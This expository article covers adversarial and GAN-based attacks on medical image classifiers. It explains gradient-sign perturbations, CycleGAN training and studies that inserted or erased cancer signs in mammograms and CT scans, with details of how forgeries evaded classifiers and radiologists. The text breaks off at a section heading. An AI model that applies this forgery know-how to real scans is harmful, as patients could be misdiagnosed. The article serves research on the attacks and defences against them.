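# Black-box attacks on image classifiers using public data and GANs, and data augmentation as a defence

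## Classifiers, GANs and what the attacker is assumed to know

A black-box attack on an image classifier is an attempt to make it give a wrong answer without using its internal parameters. Some of these attacks need nothing from the classifier. The attacker collects public images similar to those the classifier handles, trains a generative adversarial network (GAN, a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce realistic pictures) on them, and uses it to add features to a picture or remove them. Researchers have tried this mainly on medical scans, where a fake tumour could send a healthy person to surgery and an erased one could leave a cancer untreated. Money is probably the strongest motive, given the scale of health insurance fraud, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Some defences change what the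 classifier learns from, chiefly through data augmentation, while others check pictures for tampering.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A grey-scale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 50,176 brightness values. An image classifier is a function that takes an image's values and returns one label from a fixed set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ is the number of labels.

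The function is usually a neural network, which consists of simple units in layers. In the standard description, given in *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021), each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed, typically non-linear function. Convolutional networks, the kind best suited to images, also slide small filters across the picture, so the same filter can detect an edge anywhere in it. Later layers combine these results into larger shapes. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network chooses the label with the highest score.

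The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs labelled images through the network, computes the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure only measures how well the scores match the labels. It doesn't specify what pneumonia is, or that the lungs matter rather than the corners of the film.

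Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of each image, and most of the pneumonia cases in the training set come from that machine. The marker then predicts the label, and a network that uses it will often reach a lower loss than one that doesn't. Training can therefore push the weights towards the marker as readily as towards the hazy white patch a radiologist would look for. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Test images from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because they carry the same markers.

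The features need not be things a person could point to. Dong and colleagues describe a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers also use patterns that help predict the label but can disappear when the pixels change slightly.

A developer can influence all this by changing the training set. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated, cropped, brightened or noisy ones, and normally gives each copy the label of its original. It is meant to stop the network from fitting accidental details of individual pictures. If the developer also chooses the alterations without regard to the label (label-independent augmentation), the choice of alteration contains no information about the label.

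### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Much of the literature uses the term only for alterations too slight to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. Research began with this narrower sense, which is also easier to explain. The classifier that the attacker wants to mislead is called the target model.

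Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make $f(x+r)=l$ while keeping every pixel in its valid range. On AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, changes with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, were enough to get a series of unrelated photographs labelled "ostrich". Random noise has no comparable effect. On handwritten digits, crafted changes left no answers correct, while random noise with roughly sixteen times the spread still left about half correct, even though people could hardly read the digits.

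*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple classifier to show how small changes to an image can have a large effect. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products into a score $w^\top x$, so a change $\eta$ to the image moves the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ pixels and an average weight size of $m$, the score then rises by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit per pixel stays the same.

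As a made-up example for the X-ray, suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and each pixel moves by one grey level out of 255. A single pixel shifts the score by about 0.00004, but all 50,176 together shift it by almost 2. In a two-label classifier, that can raise the probability of pneumonia from 27% to 72%.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same recipe to work:

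$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The recipe keeps only the sign of each entry in that list. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photo classifier, gave to a photograph. An attacker needs $\theta$ to compute this gradient directly, and the kinds of attack differ mostly in what the attacker does when $\theta$ is unavailable.

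### Levels of access

An attack that uses the target model's parameters is a white-box attack. In the definition used by the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker also has full knowledge of the training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST's reason for studying such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attack does not use the model's parameters. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, collected 164 such attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker gets back from the model and what data the attacker starts with. NIST would call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker held data distributed identically to the training set, whereas Suya and colleagues count it as black-box.

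An attacker learns most from a black-box model when it returns a score for every label. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel slightly, submitting the image and measuring how much the score changes. Repeating this for every pixel of the X-ray would take about 50,000 queries for a single estimate, so later attacks vary many pixels at once. Some find untargeted adversarial examples (any wrong label will do) in fewer than 100 queries. Commercial services often return only the top few scores. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a model that reveals only its highest score. The adapted attack mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses no scores, which suggests that extra information helps only when attackers have worked out how to exploit it.

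Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack (2017), from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, works when the attacker sees only output labels and has no scores to guide the search. It starts with a change to the image large enough to make the label wrong, then shrinks the change while keeping the label wrong. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that this takes up to tens of thousands of queries, nearly all of them highly similar pictures, a pattern that the operator of a service can look for.

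In a no-query attack, the attacker never sees any output of the target model. An outsider may well be in this position if the classifier runs inside a hospital's own network. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) assumed an attacker with no queries, no training data and only a few images from the same problem domain, generally no more than 20. They trained small models on those images, made adversarial examples against them, and relied on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made with one model to work against a different one. Using only ten face images for each attack, they reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. The changes to the face images were not very faint, though, since each pixel could move by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 grey levels out of 255.

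The four levels run from most to least access, but access to the model is separate from access to data. An attacker may have unlimited queries but no images. Another may have a million images but no way to query the model, and GAN-based attacks matter most in that case.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator $G$, takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side forcing the other to improve. The contest has a single formula:

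$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over real images $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, the second when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training moves the discriminator's weights so as to raise $V$ and the generator's weights so as to lower it, in alternation:

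1. Draw a batch of random inputs, turn them into images with the generator, and draw an equal batch of real images.
2. Hold the generator fixed and adjust the discriminator's weights so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Draw new random inputs, generate new images and run them through the discriminator. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator's weights so that these images get a higher probability of being real.
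4. Go back to the beginning.

Step 3 works because the discriminator is itself a network, so the training program can compute how each pixel of a fake would have to change to raise the discriminator's output. The program then uses that information to adjust the generator's weights. The generator thus improves without any direct comparison between its output and a particular real picture.

The formula needs one change in practice. Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, say $D(G(z))=0.01$. At that point the slope of $\log(1-D)$ is only about 1 in size, so the generator's weights barely move. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. The slope of $\log D$ at the same point is 100, and both versions have the same fixed point.

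That place can be worked out. For a fixed generator whose images have the distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every image, and $V$ is $-\log 4$. The paper proves that this is the only optimum for the generator. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best setting at every step, and actual training satisfies neither condition. Bauer and Bindschaedler describe the usual failures. If one network becomes much better than the other, the gradient fades and learning stops. In mode collapse, the generator keeps producing the same few high-scoring images, so an attacker might get the same tumour in every scan.

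The target model appears nowhere in this procedure. All the attacker needs is images.

An attacker wants a particular picture, but a plain GAN offers no control over which one it generates. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added this control by feeding an extra input $y$ to both networks, so that $D(x)$ becomes $D(x|y)$ and $G(z)$ becomes $G(z|y)$, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. In their demonstration, $y$ was a digit from 0 to 9 and the generator drew that digit. The discriminator also needs $y$, because without it a well-drawn 3 would pass when a 7 was requested.

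The condition can also be a whole image. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes a generator that takes a source picture $s$ along with the random input, and a discriminator that judges source and result together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,x}[\log D(s,x)] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}[\log(1-D(s,G(s,z)))]$$

Earlier work had found it useful to add a conventional penalty for pixel-by-pixel distance, which ties the output to the desired picture. This form suits an attacker, who can put in a healthy scan and get out the same scan with a disease. But training it requires matched pairs, and hardly anyone has two scans of one patient that differ only in the disease. Bauer and Bindschaedler mention a GAN by Zhu and colleagues that translates between two kinds of image without such pairs.

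### Two ways to alter the same chest X-ray

Take an X-ray of a healthy chest, which the target model labels "normal". The attacker wants "pneumonia".

One way to fool a classifier is to perturb the image slightly. The attacker fixes a limit, say two grey levels out of 255, and shifts the pixels up or down within it to raise the pneumonia score as much as possible. The radiologist still sees a healthy chest, but the classifier misclassifies the image.

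The other way is feature insertion, which means changing the image so that it visibly shows, or no longer shows, something associated with another label. For example, a conditional GAN might add a hazy white patch to the lower right lung, with the ribs still faintly visible through it. Some pixels may change by 80 grey levels. The attacker now has to keep the image realistic, and a radiologist who sees only the image may report pneumonia too, like the classifier. The same technique could also remove the signs of pneumonia from a sick patient's X-ray, so that both the classifier and the radiologist miss it and the patient is sent home.

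The two attacks also differ in which wrong answers count as success. Suya and colleagues write $c(x)$ for the true label of an image and $\delta$ for the change made to it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, $f(x+\delta)\neq c(x)$, and a targeted attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta)$ is the specific label the attacker chose. These definitions are equivalent when there are only two labels but not when there are fourteen, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition a study used. Both definitions assume, as Suya and colleagues state explicitly, that the change does not alter the true label, so $c(x+\delta)=c(x)$.

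The assumption is safe for small perturbations, because the picture still shows a healthy chest and "pneumonia" is wrong about both the picture and the patient. It fails for feature insertion, where the altered picture really does show what pneumonia looks like. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" has then described the picture correctly and is wrong only about the patient, which one can discover only by checking the original scan or the patient. NIST's description of adversarial images, in which humans still recognise the original class, does not fit this case. A more accurate classifier would not help much, because even a perfect reader of X-rays would make the same mistake.

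Feature insertion does not always mislead the doctor, however. If the target model relies on the marker from the portable machine, adding that marker to the image may be enough to fool it. The radiologist recognizes the marker and reads the lungs as healthy, so only the model is wrong, this time about the image as well as the patient. A visible change can therefore mislead an expert when the inserted feature is part of what the label means, but is unlikely to when the feature was only correlated with the label in the training data.

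### Public images in place of private ones

Hospitals and companies seldom publish the images they train on. An attacker who also cannot query the target model must rely entirely on public data.

A GAN trained on public data can fool the target model because both learn from similar images. If pneumonia appears as a hazy patch in the hospital's X-rays, it will appear that way in public X-rays too. A GAN trained on public X-rays with and without pneumonia learns to add that patch, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of the target's weights depend on it. Shortcuts carry over less reliably, because the GAN can't learn to draw a marker that only one hospital's machine prints if the public images don't contain it. But if the target's developers also used the public dataset, the attacker can find its shortcuts too.

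It is less clear how closely the attacker's data must match the target's training data. Suya and colleagues distinguish between complete, partial and no overlap with the target's training distribution, and they cite evidence that attacks are much less successful without a high overlap. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* likewise lists the need for closely matching data as a drawback of attacks that rely on stand-in models. The twenty images used by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since they came from the same problem domain and included the very picture under attack. This evidence suggests that resemblance matters more than quantity.

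Suya and colleagues suggest that the most realistic attacker may be one with plenty of data that is only somewhat similar to the target's, but they found none among their 164 attacks that assumed this. Their definition of an attack requires a bounded perturbation, which excludes feature insertion, and medical GANs are a natural place to look for the missing case. Dong and colleagues note that privacy rules, rare conditions and collection costs keep medical datasets small and unbalanced, which should make a rare disease hard to forge. But they also report a warning that attackers could train GANs on outside data for widely available types of scan, such as mammograms.

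## Mammograms: adding and removing signs of cancer

Mammograms, X-ray pictures of the breast, are a natural place to try feature insertion because several research collections are public and the main question about each picture has only two answers. AI already helps to read them. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, with no more false alarms (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

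Two research groups have tried to forge mammograms with GANs. A team in Zurich trained its GAN on public images and showed the results to radiologists, but didn't test a classifier in that study. A team in Pittsburgh attacked a classifier, but trained its GAN on the same private hospital images used to train the classifier. So neither study fully tests what an attacker could do with only public images.

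### CycleGAN

Matched before-and-after scans are scarce, so *Improving lesion detection in mammograms by leveraging a Cycle-GAN-based lesion remover* uses CycleGAN. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this method by turning horses into zebras and summer landscapes into winter ones.

CycleGAN needs only two piles of images. Call the healthy mammograms $X$ and the cancer mammograms $Y$. They can come from different women and be in any order. The method trains two generators together: $G$ takes a healthy image $x$ and draws a cancerous version $G(x)$, while $F$ takes a cancer image $y$ and draws a healthy version $F(y)$. Each generator has its own discriminator. $D_Y$ learns to tell real cancer images from the output of $G$, and $D_X$ does the same for healthy images and the output of $F$. For $G$ and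 $D_Y$, the contest has the usual GAN form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)=\mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D_Y(G(x)))]$$

The other pair has the same formula with the roles swapped. Each average runs over one pile at a time, so no term compares an image with a partner from the other pile, and the method doesn't need paired images.

These two contests are not enough, because $D_Y$ only scores how much $G(x)$ looks like a cancer mammogram. If $G$ turned one woman's healthy scan into a convincing cancer scan of a different woman's breast, $D_Y$ would score it just as highly, but a radiologist with the patient's earlier scans might notice the swap at once. $G$ might also return the same cancer scan for every patient, a failure called mode collapse.

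Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any round trip that doesn't end where it started:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x))-x\|_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y))-y\|_1\big]$$

The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If $G$ gave every patient the same picture, $F$ could not work out whose breast to restore, and the first term would be large. The easiest way for $G$ to keep it small is usually to leave most of the picture alone. The full objective adds everything up:

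$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)$$

The generators are trained to lower this total and the discriminators to raise it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the round trip counts, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 10. For stability, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors and trained the discriminators on a store of the 50 most recent fakes.

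To check that both parts of the method matter, they trained networks to translate between street photographs and maps that label each pixel as road, tree, building and so on. Without the cycle term, the network produced the same map for every photograph. With only the cycle term, the output didn't resemble the target collection. The full method labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 85% for a GAN trained on matching pairs of photographs and maps.

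Part of that gap arises because the cycle loss stays low even when $G$ makes a wrong swap, as long as the swap is consistent and $F$ can undo it. The street-scene network sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings, and a network that turned Monet's paintings into photographs often turned daytime into sunset. For mammograms, this means $G$ learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of images. The formula doesn't refer to tumours, so $G$ can also learn a difference in average brightness.

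Zhu and colleagues had most success with changes of colour and texture and little with changes of shape, such as turning dogs into cats. Their method is therefore probably suited to adding tumours, since a mass in a mammogram is largely a bright patch with a particular kind of edge. Removing tumours is harder because, if $F$ erased one perfectly, the image would contain no information about where $G$ should put it back, and the second half of the cycle loss would rise. Training therefore encourages $F$ to leave some trace of the tumour.

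### A GAN trained on 680 public images

*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018) used 680 images of 334 patients from two public Portuguese collections, BCDR and INbreast. Of these images, 318 showed potentially cancerous masses and 362 came from healthy controls. The cancer label was fairly loose. It covered lesions marked as malignant in BCDR, but in INbreast it covered anything graded 3 or higher on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer, where 3 means "probably benign". The title of the journal version, *Injecting and removing suspicious features in breast imaging with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2019), replaced "malignant" with "suspicious". The team kept a further 892 images from an internal dataset out of training, 302 of them with cancer.

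For the first experiment, they shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, about a hundredth or less of the pixels in a clinical mammogram, and trained CycleGAN on an ordinary PC with a gaming graphics card. Because the dataset was small, they increased the number of training images tenfold by randomly rotating and scaling the images and changing their contrast.

The network learned the differences between the two piles in a definite order. It began with brightness and contrast, then added or removed glandular tissue, which changed the density of the whole breast. Next it learned to thicken the skin, which can be a sign of cancer. Only later did it add and erase separate masses, or turn large harmless calcifications into masses. It tended to place a new mass on top of something already there, such as an islet of breast tissue. This order makes sense given the objective, since differences that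 affect the whole image are probably the easiest to find. An altered scan could therefore differ from the original in many places besides the tumour.

Images with added masses generally looked more realistic than images with masses erased. The trace that the cycle loss encourages could partly explain this, although Becker and colleagues did not investigate it.

Three radiologists then looked at 60 images, half of them altered. Two had five years of experience and the third was a fellow in the sixth year of training. They rated how likely they would be to recall the patient on a scale from 1 to 5, and marked each image as real or modified. They knew only that "the computer" had modified some of the images.

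Becker and colleagues scored the ratings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who guesses scores 0.5. Altered images were still scored against the label of the original. A completely successful attack would push the AUC towards 0 rather than 0.5, because readers would consistently rate images of healthy women as more suspicious than images of women with cancer.

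At this size the attack had limited success. One experienced radiologist's score fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the altered images, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The other two barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.77 and from 0.67 to 0.69. On average, the readers could hardly distinguish altered from original images (0.55). *Researchers Aim to Prevent Medical Imaging Cyberattacks* (2018), a statement from the Radiological Society of North America, emphasised that last result. But two of the readers were not very good at finding real cancers in such small images either, so it isn't surprising that they missed the forgeries.

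The second experiment used larger images (512 by 408 pixels, about three times as many pixels as in the first) and up to eight graphics cards. This time the team used no data augmentation. The same three radiologists read 72 images, half from patients with cancer. Their average AUC on the original images was 0.80, and all three did worse on the altered ones.

How much worse depends on the version of the study. The preprint gives 0.69, 0.59 and 0.60 for the altered images, an average of 0.63, while the journal version gives 0.37. The average and the journal figure add up to 1, which suggests that they come from the same ratings counted in opposite directions. The preprint used the software package pROC, whose default setting automatically selects which group should score higher, and this would hide a reversal. If this explanation is right, the attack was stronger than the preprint suggested,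 and more often than not the radiologists found a healthy breast with forged signs of cancer more suspicious than a cancerous breast with the signs removed.

But they could also tell the altered images from the originals, now with AUCs of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97. The images were given away mostly by a faint grid or checkerboard pattern. A CycleGAN generator compresses the image and then enlarges it in its last layers, where the filters can overlap unevenly and contribute more to some pixels than to their neighbours. Becker and colleagues also blamed the small training set and the finer texture of the larger images. In *Impact of GAN artifacts for simulating mammograms on identifying mammographically occult cancer*, Lee, Mustafaev and Nishikawa (2023) still list checkerboard patterns among the faults of simulated mammograms.

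The Zurich team's attacker faced a trade-off. The small forgeries were hard to spot but did little on average, and the larger ones reversed the readers' judgement but were obvious. Stopping the training early is a possible compromise. In the first experiment, the grid became prominent after 160,000 training steps, so the team used an earlier version of the network. But the network learned separate masses last, so stopping too early would lose the most convincing signs of cancer. In the second experiment, stopping early didn't help. The grid seemed to worsen after 45,000 to 50,000 steps, yet the radiologists caught forgeries from step 35,000 about as easily as those from step 70,000.

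Image size changed between the experiments, but the radiologists had also learned the results of the first reading before the second and knew roughly what artefacts to look for. Part of the rise from 0.55 to 0.94 may be due to this knowledge, which a radiologist would not have on an ordinary working day.

The internal images, which were withheld from the GAN's training, provide the most direct evidence on the use of public data. Becker and colleagues found no significant difference between altered images from the public collections and altered images from the internal dataset (p = 0.81), and concluded that the network generalised well. With 72 images in total, the test could have detected only a large difference. Still, the GAN altered the internal images with no obvious loss of effect.

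The team worried about malicious software that could lie dormant on many machines, occasionally cause a misdiagnosis and gradually destroy trust in the health system. They did not consider such an attack imminent, and Becker told RSNA that it would not be feasible for at least five years. Jarrel Seah, an outside researcher quoted in Inside Science's *Neural Networks Can Manipulate Mammograms and Fool Radiologists* (2018), was more struck by how few images the GAN had needed.

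### An attack on a diagnostic model

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) forged mammograms with nearly twelve times as many pixels as Becker's larger ones and tested them on a classifier as well as radiologists. They used 4,346 images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The images came from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They used 80% of the patients for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

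The target model was a convolutional network adapted from VGG11, a standard design for classifying photographs. On real test images, it had an AUC of 0.82. For yes-or-no answers, it correctly classified 44 of the 74 cancer images and 319 of the 364 negative ones.

Zhou and colleagues also trained one generator to insert cancer and another to remove it, but they did so separately and without a cycle loss. For removal, the generator $G$ takes a cancer image $y$ and minimises

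$$-D(G(y))+\frac{\|G(y)-y\|_2^2}{\|y\|_2^2}$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score for how much the result looks like a real negative mammogram. The second term measures how far the result has moved from the original, relative to the original's overall brightness. A tumour takes up little of the breast, so repainting it costs the generator little, while repainting the whole breast would cost a lot. Unlike the cycle loss, this penalty doesn't require anyone to be able to reconstruct the tumour afterwards.

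The team first trained the generator only to reproduce its input almost exactly, then trained a new output layer for the discriminator. Finally, they trained all the networks against each other until the discriminator's average scores for real and forged images were nearly equal.

Zhou and colleagues measured success by counting how many altered images the target model misclassified, using only test images it had originally classified correctly. The model classified 42 of the 44 altered cancer images as negative (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 altered negative images as positive (65.5%). The overall success rate was 69.1% (251 of 363), which mostly reflects the insertion of cancer signs because there were far more negative images.

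Removing signs of cancer may have looked easier than adding them partly because the model already tended towards "negative", having missed 30 of the 74 real cancers. Forged cancers were therefore unlikely to be flagged much more often than real ones. The model flagged 65.5% of the forged cancers and 59.5% of the real ones.

When Zhou and colleagues relabelled each altered image according to what it now appeared to show, the model's AUC rose to 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. This suggests that the forgeries were easier to classify than real images, perhaps because the generators drew simplified or exaggerated versions of the features the model relied on. But the evidence is mixed, because the same test on images of 1024 by 832 pixels gave an AUC of only 0.79, although the attack succeeded about as often (38 of 43 removals and 202 of 303 insertions). The test set was also small, with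 images from only about 130 women.

### What the five radiologists saw

The Pittsburgh study also had five breast radiologists look for forgeries. They only marked each image as real, not real or unsure. Unlike Becker's readers, they did not diagnose the images, so the study doesn't show how often a forgery would have led them to a wrong diagnosis.

The radiologists began with 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution. They then judged another 100 without knowing that these were also all real. The main test had 436 images, half of them forged. For training, each radiologist then studied 100 sets, each containing a real image, its forged version and a picture of the difference between them, with no further explanation. A final test used 440 new images, again half forged.

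| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Forgeries spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |
| Average | 46%, 49% | 83%, 78% |

The range usually quoted from this study, 29% to 71%, is the share of forgeries the readers spotted before training. UPMC (2021), the medical centre's announcement, presented this range as the readers' accuracy in telling real from fake, but that accuracy was 53% to 82%. The share of forgeries spotted means little without the last column. Reader 5 caught 44% of the forgeries but also called 39% of the real images fake, which is close to guessing. When all 100 images were real, the readers accepted 53% to 92% of them as real.

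On average, training made little difference to accuracy, which was about 64% both before and after. Only Reader 3 clearly improved, from 67% to 75%. Reader 2 caught more forgeries but also rejected more real images, which looks more like increased suspicion than improved skill. Reader 5 got worse at spotting forgeries. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless thought training showed promise for experienced readers, and argued that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms in order to catch more attacks.

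When attacks are rare, relying on visual inspection alone would mean rejecting many real images to catch each forgery. Half the images in the test were forged, but almost none would be in a hospital. If one image in 1,000 were forged, Reader 4, the best of the five, would have a 71% chance of catching it but would also reject about 60 of the 999 real images.

Readers 1 and 2 also judged the smaller forgeries. Before training, their overall accuracy was 77% and 61% on these, compared with 61% and 58% on the larger ones. The larger forgeries were harder to spot, the opposite of what Becker and colleagues had found. A GAN must reproduce more detail at higher resolution, but that evidently isn't enough to expose a forgery. Zhou and colleagues had about five times as many training images as Becker and colleagues, and their generators learned to copy a mammogram faithfully before learning to change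 one. Either difference could explain the better images, and the study did not separate them.

### How much public data can do

In Zhou's attack, the GAN and the target model were trained on the same hospital's private mammogram collection, an advantage an outsider would lack. The GAN therefore learned how cancer looks in images from that hospital's machines and patients.

Zhou and colleagues also built the GAN's discriminator from the target model. To speed up training, they copied the target's structure and trained weights, replacing only the output layer. In the final stage of adversarial training, they trained the copied feature-detecting layers at a tenth of the learning rate used for the layers after them. The generators were therefore trained to fool a discriminator that probably still processed images much as the target did. Because this uses the target model's parameters, it is a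 white-box attack, even though the team never used the target's own output to calculate how to change each image. How much the copied weights helped is unknown, because the study didn't include a GAN that started from other weights.

Zhou and colleagues write that attackers might be able to train such GANs on outside images because mammography is widely available. This is plausible, but their 69.1% result is not evidence for it.

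A smaller study by members of the Zurich team, *Adversarial Augmentation for Enhancing Classification of Mammography Images* (Jendele, Skopek and colleagues, 2019), comes closer. It trained a CycleGAN on BCDR alone, with only 99 cancer images and 850 healthy ones. The target was a separate network that outlines suspicious areas and classifies an image as cancerous if any of them scores high enough. Its design was adapted from the runner-up in an international breast cancer detection challenge. The GAN received neither the target's parameters nor its outputs, so this was in effect a no-query attack.

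The team tested both networks on INbreast, a dataset it had not used to train either one. Of the images that the target had classified correctly, 38.5% received a different label after passing through the GAN. Jendele and colleagues mainly wanted to use the GAN to enlarge training sets, and this test was preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence on public data from either group.

The attacker and the target shared some data, since the target had also trained on BCDR. BCDR supplied 99 of the 771 cancer images available for developing the target, and 850 of the 1,810 images of healthy breasts. The other cancer images came from CBIS-DDSM, an American collection. A hospital's private model might share no data with the attacker, and the study doesn't show how far the success rate would then fall.

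A more serious complication is that the GAN often left checkerboard and S-shaped patterns in the images, which measured only 256 by 204 pixels. Some labels may have changed because of these patterns rather than any forged sign of cancer. A useful control would have been to pass the images through a network that leaves similar artefacts without adding or removing signs of cancer. The difference between 38.5% and Zhou's 69.1% also doesn't measure how much access to the target helps an attacker, because the two studies used different GANs, target models and image sizes.

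Public images were therefore enough to mislead radiologists about small mammograms and to change a substantial minority of one research model's outputs. These experiments do not show whether public images are also enough for a successful attack on a commercial screening system at full resolution and without visible artefacts.

### Newer image generators

Some of the technical obstacles of 2018 have since become less serious. Recent studies often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections. RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) describes a test in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them produced by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the ChatGPT images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished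 them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%. As in Pittsburgh, experience didn't seem to help. An attacker who alters a real scan can keep most of the original picture, which might make the forgery even harder to see than these entirely synthetic X-rays.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a medical system may appear resistant to small perturbations but still be vulnerable to realistic changes made by a generator.

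*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to erase lesions from mammograms. The aim is to create extra training images, which improved the sensitivity of four kinds of classifier. The model is trained only on healthy mammograms. It erases a lesion by filling a marked box with normal-looking tissue, so it does not need to change the brightness or density of the whole breast, which Becker's CycleGAN did. It also needs no second generator to put the lesion back. An attacker who adapted this method would have to know where the tumour was, but could train the model without any images of cancer.

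## CT-GAN: altering lung nodules in three-dimensional scans

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body. Radiologists follow a suspicious lump from one slice to the next, so a forged lump has to look right in three dimensions. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) produced such forgeries with GANs trained only on public scans. Three radiologists who didn't know about the forgeries diagnosed cancer in nearly all the patients with fake tumours, and declared healthy nearly all the patients whose tumours the team had erased.

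The team worked with lung nodules, which are small, round masses of tissue. Most nodules less than 8 mm across are benign. Larger ones may be cancerous, and having several large ones raises the risk further. A radiologist's diagnosis therefore depends heavily on a few small spots, which makes lung cancer convenient to fake in a scan.

### Filling in a hole

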